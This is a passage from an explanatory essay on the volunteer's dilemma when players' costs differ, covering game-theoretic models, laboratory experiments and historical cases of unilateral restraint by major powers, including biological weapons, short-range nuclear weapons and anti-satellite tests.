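He and colleagues present their work as contradicting an earlier model by Selten in which only a strong player could provide the good. Whether the strongest player acting is the only stable outcome depends on the definition of stable. A strategy is usually called evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative can't spread once nearly everyone has adopted the strategy. If animals can tell whether they are strong or weak, "the weak one acts" and "the strong one acts" are both stable by this definition. When the weak one acts, a weak animal that stopped volunteering would reduce its payoff from 5 to 0, and a strong animal that started would reduce its payoff from 10 to 6, so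 neither change would spread.

Under a stricter definition, used in Myatt and Wallace's analysis, an outcome is stable if the population would spend most of its time there when rare mistakes keep disturbing it. With two players and equal stakes, the only stable outcome is the one in which the strong player acts.

In groups with several weak players, He and colleagues find that the strong player either always volunteers or never does, while the weak players randomise. For example, if each of two weak players has a cost of 5 and volunteers half the time, a strong player with a cost of 4 does better by not volunteering.

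Randomising is stable among the weak players because if more of them volunteer, volunteering becomes less worthwhile for each, and the number falls again. Randomising between strong and weak players isn't stable in the same way. If the strong volunteer more often, the weak have less reason to, which gives the strong even more reason to volunteer.

But the weak players can do this only in small groups. He and colleagues find that each weak player volunteers less often as the group grows. With four weak players in the example, each volunteers about 21% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is just under 40%. With five, that chance would be about 42%, which is above the strong player's cost ratio of 0.4, so the strong player would start to volunteer and the weak players would stop. A strong player with a bigger advantage would start to volunteer in a smaller group.

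### When players can wait

Bystanders at a lake can watch for a few seconds to see whether anyone else moves, rather than all choosing at once. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, describes this version of the game, in which each player decides how long to wait in the hope that somebody else will volunteer first, even though the delay itself reduces payoffs. Weesie had already analysed Diekmann's lake example as a problem of timing in a 1993 article.

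Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff applied it to public goods in *Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing* (1984), assuming that players value the good equally but don't know one another's costs. They found an equilibrium in which players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost acts first.

Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, object that this doesn't settle who will volunteer, because a war of attrition with no end date has infinitely many equilibria. Even when everyone's costs are known, any player could be the one who volunteers immediately, just as in the one-off game. The paper shows that two standard tests for ruling out implausible equilibria, which check whether an equilibrium survives small errors by the players, don't eliminate any of these.

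But if everybody knows that the game will end, it almost always has just one outcome. Suppose Chloe and Dan share a flat for 12 weeks, and one of them has to do a big clean that will last for the rest of the tenancy. Each gains 1 for every week the flat is clean. Chloe loses 3 if she does the job, and Dan loses 5 if he does it. For simplicity, assume that they care equally about every week.

After week 7, fewer than five weeks remain, so cleaning the flat is no longer worthwhile for Dan, but it is still worthwhile for Chloe until week 9. If the flat is still dirty just after week 7, Chloe knows that Dan will never clean it, so she will clean it immediately.

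Between weeks 2 and 7, Dan knows that Chloe will clean by week 7. He loses less than 5 by waiting, so he waits. Chloe can work this out, and since she will have to clean anyway, she would rather do it now and enjoy the result for longer. Before week 2, Dan therefore expects Chloe to clean by week 2, so he waits then too, and Chloe cleans the flat on the first day.

Bilodeau and Slivinski prove that this reasoning works for any number of players. The player who volunteers is the one for whom the job would remain worth doing the longest if nobody else were going to do it. For each player, the last moment at which it is worth doing is

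t = T − (1/r) × ln(B/(B − 1))

where T is when the player's benefits end, r is the rate at which the player discounts the future, and B is the ratio of benefit to cost. B compares the value of the good over an unlimited future, minus any running costs, with the one-off cost of volunteering. Without running costs, it is the cost ratio turned upside down. So if players differ only in their cost ratios, the player with the lowest one volunteers at once.

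Bilodeau and Slivinski argue that this outcome is the most plausible even without an end date, because it stays the same however far off the end date is. They also point out that many real cases do have an end. For example, help can save someone in a burning building only if it arrives within minutes.

The result holds even if players care who does the job. Dan might think that Chloe cleans badly, but as long as he would rather have her do it than do it himself, his opinion doesn't change who volunteers. If he would rather do it himself, it is no longer a waiting game, and he might volunteer just to stop her.

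The reasoning relies on strong assumptions, though. Dan has to be sure that Chloe will reason backwards from the end of the tenancy, and Chloe has to be sure that Dan is sure. The conclusion also doesn't depend on how much their costs differ. If Chloe's cost of cleaning were 4.9 instead of 3, she would still clean on the first day and Dan would still do nothing.

Kim and Kwon (2022), in *Investment in the common good*, study this sensitivity in a model of two firms that can each pay to improve something both benefit from, such as generic advertising for orange juice. If the firms can invest only once, the slightest difference in their costs removes the mixed equilibrium in which both wait a random length of time before investing. But if the benefit wears off and the firms can invest repeatedly, that equilibrium disappears only when the difference is large enough. They suggest that policymakers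 could widen the gap, for example by subsidising one firm more than the other. Dirty flats also need cleaning more than once, so their result seems a good reason not to expect Chloe to act at once when her advantage is small.

### When the cheapest volunteer can afford to wait

A player with a lower cost of volunteering may also suffer less from the delay. Suppose Chloe minds the mess half as much as Dan does, so she gains 0.5 from each clean week while he still gains 1. Cleaning still costs her 3, but she now needs six clean weeks to recover that, so it is worth doing only until week 6. For Dan, it is worth doing until week 7. The earlier reasoning now applies with the roles reversed, and Dan cleans on the first day, although it costs him 5 and would have cost Chloe only 3.

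Chloe's cost is 60% of Dan's, so she loses her advantage once her weekly gain is also only 60% of his. She would then gain 0.6 per week, and both would need five weeks to recover their costs. The same comparison of costs with stakes decides who is strong in the one-off game.

Moving out early could also let Chloe wait. If she left after week 9, she would find the job worth doing only until week 6, even if she minded the mess as much as Dan. Bilodeau and Slivinski give the example of academics close to retirement, who are less likely than their younger colleagues to volunteer to chair the department.

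Bilodeau and Slivinski conclude that the most impatient player volunteers, other things being equal. One of the things they hold equal is B, which itself depends on impatience, because a player who discounts the future heavily puts a lower value on later benefits. To have the same B as a patient player, an impatient one must get more benefit per week or have a lower cost of volunteering.

If both players instead have the same weekly benefit and the same cost, the result reverses. Suppose two flatmates each gain 1 per clean week and cleaning has a cost of 3 for either of them. The job is worth doing until week 9 for a flatmate who doesn't discount the future, but only until about week 7.4 for one who discounts it at 20% a week. The patient flatmate therefore cleans on the first day. So a low-cost volunteer whose only other difference is patience is still likely to be the one who acts, but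 one who loses little from the delay might not be.

Waiting games also give players a reason to seem able to hold out. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, considers games with a deadline in which players don't know exactly how much the others value winning. Small differences in how strong the players seem have large effects, and the one who seems weaker gives in quickly. "Strength" here means having more to gain from holding out, which in a volunteer's dilemma would usually make someone a weak player in Diekmann's sense. Myatt also finds that the less certain others are about a player, the stronger that player tends to be. At the lake, a good swimmer whom nobody has seen swim would have a better chance of not having to go into the water.

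## Who acts in experiments when one player's cost is lowest?

Diekmann tested both predictions on 328 students who agreed, over lunch at the University of Mannheim, to fill in a questionnaire. Each student read one version of the volunteer's dilemma and made a single choice. The benefit was always 100 points, which he promised to exchange for 10 German marks, about $6 at the time. The students chose as if they had co-players, but he didn't match them with any.

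He also asked the students what they expected the others to do and what they would then earn. He excluded the 27 students who got their earnings wrong, which left 301. All 27 had read a version with unequal costs, so unequal costs seem to make the game harder to follow.

The table below compares the students' choices with the fully mixed equilibrium. The rival prediction is that the strongest player acts alone, so strong players would volunteer 100% of the time and weak players 0%.

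| Group size | Player's own cost | Other players' costs | Volunteering in the mixed equilibrium | Students who volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 90% | 19% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 84% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 7% |
| 5 | 50 | all 50 | 16% | 28% |
| 5 | 40 | all 50 | 1% | 30% |
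| 5 | 50 | one 40, three 50 | 20% | 56% |

When students played in pairs with volunteering costs of 10 and 50, 95% of the strong players, who had the lower cost, volunteered, but only 19% of the weak players did. This is much as most people would expect, but in the mixed equilibrium the weak player volunteers far more often than the strong one.

In the pairs, students whose own cost was 50 volunteered less often when the other player's cost was lower. 61% volunteered when the other player's cost was also 50, 45% when it was 40, and 19% when it was 10. In the mixed equilibrium, they would have volunteered more often as the other player's cost fell. A player's own cost has no effect in the two-player mixed equilibrium, but it did affect how often students volunteered. With the other player's cost fixed at 50, the share who volunteered rose from 61% to 67% to 95% as the student's own cost fell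 from 50 to 40 to 10.

The evidence that the strong player acts more often is weaker when costs are close. With costs of 40 and 50, 20 of the 30 strong players and 13 of the 29 weak ones volunteered, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in eleven. If we paired these students at random, nobody would act in 18% of pairs, compared with 4% when the costs were 10 and 50.

In groups of five, the order reversed. Only 8 of the 27 strong players volunteered, compared with 15 of the 27 weak ones. With so few people, this difference is only just distinguishable from chance. Diekmann suspected that the weak players' result was an outlier, because volunteering had been lower in all three of his earlier experiments with equal players.

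Even if he was right about the weak players, that doesn't explain why the strong ones behaved as they did. Thirty percent of them volunteered, almost the same as the 28% in groups of five equals and less than half the 67% of strong players who volunteered in pairs with the same costs. Having the lowest cost seems to have made no difference to whether they volunteered.

These choices don't fit any equilibrium well. If four weak players each volunteer 56% of the time, the chance that nobody else will act is about 4% for a strong player. A strong player should volunteer only if that chance exceeds 40%. For a weak player, the chance is about 6% and the threshold is 50%, so students in both roles would have done better not to volunteer.

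### Players who make mistakes

Kawagoe and colleagues reanalysed these results to see whether a theory that allows for mistakes would do better. They tried several, and the best fit came from quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this model, players don't always choose the better option, but they choose it more often when it is better by a larger amount. A player volunteers with probability

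p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ × (value of staying out − value of volunteering)))

where λ measures how carefully people choose. If λ is zero, everyone tosses a coin. As λ grows, mistakes become rarer.

The value of staying out depends on how often the others volunteer, and they make mistakes too. In equilibrium, the players' probabilities of volunteering are all consistent with one another. With costs of 10 and 50 and an illustrative λ of 0.03, the strong player volunteers 88% of the time and the weak player 24%. For the weak player, staying out is worth 88 points on average and volunteering is worth 50, and putting the difference of 38 into the formula gives 24%. For the strong player, staying out is worth 24 points on average and volunteering is worth 90, which gives 88%.

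With the same λ and costs of 40 and 50, the strong player volunteers 66% of the time in a pair and 38% of the time in a group of five. The strong player in the larger group has four others who might act, so volunteering is less attractive even if each of the others is fairly unlikely to do so. This is a simple explanation of why strong players volunteered so much less in the larger groups.

Mistakes don't explain why the weak players volunteered more than the strong ones. In the example, the weak players volunteer 30% of the time, still less than the strong player. If we start with players who toss a coin and gradually reduce their mistakes, the weak can never overtake the strong as long as everyone has the same stake. Before overtaking the strong player, they would have to volunteer equally often. Everyone would then face the same chance that nobody else will act, so the player with the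 lowest cost would have the most reason to volunteer.

The model's success shouldn't count against the idea that the strongest player acts. In pairs, as mistakes become rarer, the model's solution approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which the strong player volunteers and the weak player doesn't.

### When the weaker player has more to gain

In November 2016, Kawagoe and colleagues ran an experiment at Chuo University in Japan, this time matching the students into real groups. Volunteering cost a strong player 200 yen and a weak player 400. The researchers varied the benefits, and in some sessions the weak players had more to gain. Each student played a two-player game and a three-player game, and didn't learn the result of the first before playing the second.

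| Group | Benefit (strong, weak) | Cost ratio (strong, weak) | Strong players who volunteered | Weak players who volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong, one weak | 600, 600 | 0.33, 0.67 | 87% | 13% |
| One strong, one weak | 600, 1,000 | 0.33, 0.40 | 80% | 40% |
| One strong, one weak | 350, 600 | 0.57, 0.67 | 33% | 47% |
| One strong, two weak | 1,000, 1,000 | 0.20, 0.40 | 75% | 38% |
| One strong, two weak | 1,000, 1,800 | 0.20, 0.22 | 33% | 54% |
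| One strong, two weak | 600, 1,000 | 0.33, 0.40 | 33% | 46% |
| Two strong, one weak | 1,000, 1,000 | 0.20, 0.40 | 54% | 23% |
| Two strong, one weak | 1,000, 1,800 | 0.20, 0.22 | 50% | 62% |
| Two strong, one weak | 600, 1,000 | 0.33, 0.40 | 45% | 50% |

When the benefits were equal, strong players volunteered more often than weak players in all three kinds of group. Across those sessions, 68% of strong players and 27% of weak players volunteered. In the six sessions where weak players had the larger benefit, 47% of strong players and 50% of weak players volunteered, and weak players volunteered more often in five of the six. Each session had only 10 to 15 groups, so any single reversal means little, but strong players no longer had a clear lead.

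In those six sessions, one player had a lower cost of volunteering and the other had a larger benefit. The low-cost player always had the lower ratio of cost to benefit, but usually by a small margin. The high-cost player always had the larger net gain, meaning benefit minus cost. For example, a low-cost player with a benefit of 600 had a net gain of 400 from volunteering, while a high-cost player with a benefit of 1,000 had a net gain of 600.

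These students don't seem to have followed the cost ratio closely, and they may have been weighing several things at once. When the low-cost player also has more to gain, people mostly expect that player to act, but when someone else has more to gain, we can't be confident about who will volunteer, or that anyone will. In the pairs with benefits of 350 and 600, neither player volunteered in 40% of cases.

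The experiment didn't include the clearest conflict, in which one player has the lower cost but the other has the lower cost ratio, as with the swimmer and the victim's parent.

Kawagoe and colleagues conclude that neither the mixed equilibrium nor risk dominance explains their data, and that quantal response equilibrium again fits best. They score the models by log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when a model gives a higher probability to what people did. Over the 306 decisions, the fully mixed equilibrium scores −237, which is worse than the −212 for a model in which everyone tosses a coin. Quantal response equilibrium scores −202, about halfway between the coin-toss model and the score of about −193 for a model that matches the percentage in every role and session exactly.

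### Punishing a thief

To study repeated encounters, Przepiorka and Diekmann had 252 students in Zurich play 30 rounds of a game about theft. In each round, one player could steal 50 points from each of the others, who numbered either two or five. After a theft, each victim decided whether to pay to punish the thief, and one punishment was enough to return everyone's points. The victims therefore faced a volunteer's dilemma with a stake of 50 points each.

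In some groups, any victim who punished the thief paid 25. In others, the strong victim paid 25 to punish and a weak victim paid 35. The computer formed new groups and assigned new roles after every round, so a person could be the strong victim in one round and a weak victim or the thief in the next.

In the first 15 rounds, victims in equal groups punished 47% of the time in pairs and 24% of the time in fives. In the unequal groups, the strong victim punished 88% of the time in pairs and 73% in fives, while the weak victims rarely did. The strong victim's cost was 25, the same as each victim's in the equal groups, and only the weak victims' costs were higher.

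In the larger unequal groups, the strong victim's rate rose over time, reaching 84% in rounds 11 to 15, close to the 90% in pairs. The equal groups still differed by size, with rates of 23% in groups of five and 52% in pairs. Przepiorka and Diekmann suggest that people in a larger group may need longer to notice that one of them has a lower cost, even though the instructions say so. They hadn't planned to compare blocks of rounds, and they say further experiments are needed to confirm this explanation.

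Even in those later rounds, groups of five had the wrong number of punishers more often than pairs did. Players in the larger groups seem to have learned first that the strong victim should act, and had not yet fully learned that nobody else needed to. In the last 15 rounds, thieves also had to pay a penalty of 60 if anyone punished them. Thefts became much rarer, but the victims' behaviour was similar.

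Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) had earlier found, in *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment*, that unequal costs let group members coordinate, without communicating, so that only the strongest one punished. Punishment became more effective and less wasteful.

### Acting at a net loss

If players are purely selfish, the strongest should stop volunteering when the cost exceeds the benefit. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) tested this with 216 students in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*. Each group had one possible thief and three victims, who could each lose 50 points. In one version, punishing cost the strong victim 55 points and each of the other two 65. Even the strong victim would pay 55 points to recover 50, so a purely selfish victim would never punish, and this version isn't a volunteer's dilemma.

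But victims did punish, and the strong victim was much more likely to punish than the others. The groups punished 60% of thefts in this version, compared with 44% when all three victims had a cost of 55. The strong victim's incentives were the same in both versions. Raising the other two victims' costs made punishment less attractive on average, but it let everyone tell who should punish.

The same thing happened in the ordinary volunteer's dilemma. Punishing cost every victim 25 in the equal groups, while in the unequal groups it cost the strong victim 25 and the others 35. The equal groups punished 73% of thefts and the unequal groups 81%. Exactly one victim punished in 50% of cases in the equal groups and 66% in the unequal ones. Once there was a penalty for being caught, thieves seem to have taken this difference into account. Players stole in 39% of cases when their victims had equal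 costs and 21% when one victim was stronger.

This is good evidence that the lowest cost works as a signal as well as an incentive. A role that people recognise can lead someone to act even when acting isn't profitable. But the desire to punish a thief probably mattered too, since some victims paid to punish even when nobody had a lower cost. People might be less willing to accept a net loss where there was no wrongdoer to punish.

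### Several strong players

In *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment* (Healy and Pate, 2018), 144 students at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles played a simpler version over 24 rounds, in groups of two or six. Everyone in a group received $1 if at least one person volunteered. Volunteering cost either 20 or 60 cents, and the cost changed from round to round. After each round, the students learned whether anyone had volunteered, but not how many had.

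*Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (Healy and Pate, 2009), which appears to be an earlier report on the same experiment as the 2018 article, gives the percentages for each group size. When everyone knew the costs, the strong player in an unequal pair volunteered 92% of the time and the weak player 16%. In an unequal group of six, with three low-cost and three high-cost players, the strong players volunteered 53% of the time and the weak players 6.5%. The 2018 article reports 91.9% against 6.5%, but in the earlier report the first figure comes from pairs and the second from groups of six.

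The larger groups had three equally strong players who couldn't be told apart by cost, so those three faced a smaller volunteer's dilemma of their own. If the three weak players stay out and the three strong ones randomise, each strong player should volunteer about 55% of the time, very close to the observed 53%. The drop from 92% therefore doesn't mean that the larger groups failed to recognise who was strong. People can apparently use cost to narrow down the candidates, but the remaining candidates still face the original problem of who should volunteer.

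If each player chose independently at the average rates, two or more of the strong players would volunteer in about 55% of rounds, and nobody would volunteer in about 8%. The chance that nobody acts is similar in the unequal pairs, about 7%, but the strong players waste much more effort by duplicating it.

Healy and Pate also ran sessions in which players knew only their own cost for certain. The overall volunteering rate rose from 37.5% to 46.5%, but groups did no better because the extra volunteers often duplicated someone else's effort. The earlier report's averages imply that in unequal pairs the strong player's rate fell to about 77% and the weak player's rose to about 38%. Most strong players still volunteered because a low cost is itself a reason to do so, but weak players no longer knew that they could safely leave it to someone else.

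### Why did groups of five behave so differently?

In groups of five, the strong player volunteered 30% of the time in the 1993 experiment, whereas the strong victim punished 73% of the time in the 2018 experiment, rising to 84%. The most obvious difference is that the Mannheim students made one choice without seeing a result, while the Zurich students could learn over many rounds what others were likely to do.

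Practice probably helped, because the strong victim's rate rose over time. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the two experiments also differed in other ways.

The gap between the players' cost ratios was larger in Zurich (0.5 and 0.7) than in Mannheim (0.4 and 0.5), so it was easier to see which player was strong. The gap was also large enough to rule out the fully mixed equilibrium, which only just existed in Mannheim.

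The one-shot games in Japan suggest that the cost gap matters even without practice. In the groups of three with equal benefits, the cost ratios were 0.2 for the strong player and 0.4 for the two weak players. Strong players volunteered 75% of the time and weak players 38%, although nobody had played the three-player game before. This shows that a strong player can stand out in a group of three on the first attempt, though the result may not hold in groups of five.

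Another difference is that the Zurich students took turns at being strong. Someone who paid to punish a thief in one round could expect another person to do it in a later round, so the burden would even out. Healy and Pate also describe their students as taking turns, volunteering when their own cost was low. The groups changed after each round, so nobody could repay a particular person, but people could still follow a rule that would benefit everyone over the session.

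Diekmann and Przepiorka point out in *Take one for the team!* that sanctions can't explain how a norm starts, because they presuppose the behaviour they enforce. Differences in cost could start a norm like this one. A few strong players act, the others come to expect it, and that expectation gives the next strong player a reason to act.

None of these experiments changed only the number of rounds. An experiment could separate the effect of practice from that of the cost gap by having groups of five play many rounds with the Mannheim costs of 40 and 50. If strong players still volunteered only 30% of the time after 15 rounds, the narrow gap would be a better explanation than lack of practice.

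### Outside the computer room

Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a field experiment by Cramer and colleagues in which participants heard somebody fall from a ladder. Students were less likely to help when another person was present than when they were alone, while trained nurses were equally likely to help in both cases. This fits the idea that a competent person doesn't leave an emergency to others, although the nurses may also have felt a professional duty to help.

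Przepiorka and Diekmann also cite research in which chimpanzees faced a volunteer's dilemma and the highest-ranking member of the group acted alone. They consider this consistent with their own results because higher-ranking chimpanzees have lower costs of acting. But higher-ranking chimpanzees also differ in other ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

The laboratory experiments separate these causes much better, because the researchers assigned costs at random. But very little was at stake. In the 2015 Zurich experiment, a theft took half a Swiss franc from each victim, and in Los Angeles a failure cost each player a dollar or less. A strong player who fails to act 8% or 12% of the time does little harm in these games. The same failure rate would be alarming if the bad outcome were a death, though people might then take more care.

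In the main versions, players also knew exactly what volunteering would cost each type of player, and nobody could gain by pretending to be weak. In many real situations, people have to estimate these costs and may disagree about who is strongest. The results from Los Angeles suggest that this uncertainty would make coordination harder, even when every player knows their own cost.

One volunteer was also certain to be enough to produce the benefit in these experiments. If the benefit were worth 100 points to each player and each volunteer had an independent 50% chance of producing it, a second volunteer would raise the chance of success from 50% to 75%, which is worth 25 points to each player. Anyone with a cost below 25 would want to join the first volunteer, and leaving the task to the strongest player alone would no longer be best for the group.

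## Have the most powerful states held back first in other fields?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that when unequal members of a group share a benefit, the largest tends to contribute more than its share. He called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. States are a harder test of the idea than students in a laboratory, because no experimenter sets what each must give up to contribute, and states can harm one another.

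### Why large allies pay more

Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) applied the argument to military alliances. Forces that deter an attack on one ally usually protect the others too, at little extra cost, and that protection is hard to withhold from an ally that pays very little.

Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Both can buy defence at the same price, but Big Atlantis values it more. Suppose each unit costs 5.5 and has the following value to each country:

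| Unit of defence | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Second | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Fifth | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy four units and Little Atlantis one. If they became allies and kept buying five units between them, the fifth would be worth only 4 to Big Atlantis, so it would cut back to three. Little Atlantis would then be paying 5.5 for a fourth unit that is worth 3 to it, so it would stop buying. Big Atlantis would go back to four. That is the only stable outcome, and it leaves the alliance with too little defence, because a fifth unit is worth 6 to the two countries together but neither will pay for it alone.

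In a volunteer's dilemma, the weak player acting alone is also an equilibrium, because one act is enough. In the alliance model it isn't, because if Little Atlantis bought its one unit, Big Atlantis would still want three more, and Little Atlantis would then drop out. So the alliance model gives a definite prediction, unlike the volunteer's dilemma. Big Atlantis is strong only in that it has a larger stake, since both countries pay the same price.

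The example understates how much the small country pays. Olson and Zeckhauser note that a country becomes less willing to buy more defence as it gives up more of other things, which makes the split between the two countries less extreme.

"An Economic Theory of Alliances" used 1964 data on 14 NATO members to test the prediction that members with larger national incomes spend a larger share of them on defence. The United States spent 9.0% of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. The United States accounted for 60% of the allies' combined income and 71% of their defence spending. Across the 14 members, the rank correlation between national income and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

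Portugal doesn't fit the pattern. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share, 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that it was using troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, a national aim rather than an alliance one. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73. But without the United States it falls to 0.36, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 countries. The figures are good evidence that the United States paid more than its share, but much weaker evidence that size mattered among the rest.

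Olson and Zeckhauser think that small allies usually have a better bargaining position than a large ally that wants them to contribute more. The large country loses more if it carries out a threat to withdraw its forces, because it values them more. It also has less to gain, because even a successful threat would bring only a small country's contribution.

### Does it take a dominant state?

Political scientists developed a similar idea into hegemonic stability theory, the theory that the world gets public goods such as open trade when one state is dominant enough to supply them. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes two versions. In the benevolent version, the dominant state provides these goods and the rest free-ride. In the coercive version, it forces the others to contribute, so they are not exploiting it.

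Both versions assume that the other states can't act together, which Snidal disputes. Suppose a public good costs 10, and it is worth 12 to the dominant state and 4 to each of two others. Only the dominant state can supply it, since the other two would gain just 8 between them. Now suppose the dominant state weakens, and the good is worth 8 to it and 6 to each of the others. No state will pay for the good alone, but any two could split the cost equally and each gain more than it paid.

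Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agree with Snidal that cooperation needn't vanish when a dominant state declines, but they reject his defence of that conclusion and offer a different model. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, reports that critics have also attacked the assumption that trade is a public good. A country can, after all, lower its tariffs for some partners and not for others.

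### How giving up a weapon differs

The United States made Denmark safer by paying for troops in Germany, even if Denmark did nothing, but when the United States gives up a type of weapon, Denmark's safety depends partly on whether America's rivals do the same.

Unlike a volunteer in the basic game, a state that gives up a weapon can't be sure of the benefit, because the danger may remain. A rival that free-rides keeps a weapon it can use against that state, whereas an ally that free-rides only fails to help.

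Olson and Zeckhauser also note that armies serve national purposes as well as shared ones, which leads allies to keep bigger forces than they otherwise would. These national benefits make defence easier to supply but restraint harder. Restraint is also harder to verify than defence, because a country can display a new division but can't easily prove that it has no secret laboratory.

There are exceptions. A state can act alone to reduce the danger that its own warheads might be stolen or go off by accident.

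### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, set out the terms in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States renounced all biological warfare, including with agents that only incapacitate people, and limited itself to defensive research. That research could still cover the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was needed to plan defences. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

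But Nixon kept US chemical weapons to deter and respond to chemical attacks, and promised only that the United States would not use them first.

Giving up biological weapons probably did little to weaken the United States militarily, because it could threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying that he would respond that way. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep an offensive capability, so not everyone thought biological weapons were dispensable. The United States also had an interest in stopping their spread, because they are cheap compared with nuclear weapons and so appeal more to a poor country than to one that already has thousands of warheads.

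The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* that America's leading role gave it an important and "possibly decisive" effect on whether others held back. At first he seemed to be right. Britain had already given up its programme and was proposing a treaty. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

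Yet at the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities and a testing site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for wartime, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems.

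Nobody could check whether states were complying with the treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union had removed the on-site inspections in Britain's draft. Western governments got firm evidence of the Soviet programme only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. Over the next two years, British and American leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and agreed to let inspectors into the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996.

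It is unclear whether American restraint encouraged the Soviet expansion. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, so it doesn't seem to have needed an American programme to justify it. After Nixon's announcement, American agencies kept using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. They did this without the White House's knowledge, and stopped in mid-1971. If Soviet leaders believed the story, they would have seen no American restraint to match. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the story didn't influence those leaders, though the documents he obtained don't settle the matter.

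The science also changed soon afterwards. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, emphasises that powerful new biotechnologies drove the expansion of the Soviet programme. American officials in 1969 were judging the value of weapons made by older methods. A weapon that the leading state can easily do without may become more valuable once only a rival is improving it.

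The Soviet programme turned out to do little direct damage to American security. Leitenberg found no evidence of a missile that could carry these agents across the ocean, and the bombers couldn't reach any part of the United States except Alaska. The likely targets were China and America's European allies, so much of the risk of American restraint fell on other countries.

Checking compliance remains a problem. Arms Control Today (2005) reported that the State Department was still accusing Russia of keeping an offensive programme. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that talks on strengthening the treaty were in procedural deadlock at the end of 2025.

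### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He also took American bombers off alert. Susan Koch, who had worked on arms control for Bush's National Security Council, writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012) that crews taxied their aircraft out of the alert areas the next day, leaving no bomber on alert for the first time in more than 30 years.

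Bush's measures involved many more weapons than Nixon's decision, but the weapons had lost much of their purpose. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer. Short-range missiles and artillery shells kept in Germany would, if fired, have exploded in Germany or in countries that were no longer enemies. Bush kept the short-range weapons that aircraft carried and most of the long-range arsenal.

President George H. W. Bush said the United States would go ahead with its nuclear withdrawals whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited Gorbachev to take similar steps (*When the Nuke Plan Changed*, *Air & Space Forces Magazine*). On 5 October 1991, Gorbachev promised to match the withdrawals and to take 500 missiles off alert. Yeltsin confirmed and extended those promises in January 1992. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, which Koch (2018) calls the largest reduction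 the country has made in so short a time.

The National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified documents on the episode, points out that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, so this was not simply a case of the leader acting and its rival following. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to agree. Plotters had attempted a coup in August, the republics were breaking away, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were scattered among them. Bringing those weapons back to guarded sites made the Soviet government safer too, and would have been sensible even if Bush had done nothing.

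The promises included no inspections, and Corin, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes them as politically but not legally binding, and impossible to verify. The lack of verification was one of the tradeoffs for speed. The two countries had spent nine years negotiating START, the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed in July 1991, whereas Bush's staff prepared his initiative in three weeks, according to Koch's account in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016). American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Outside estimates in recent years put Russia's stockpile at 1,000 to 2,000 short-range warheads, several times the American number.

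### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of this kind, and urged other countries to do the same.

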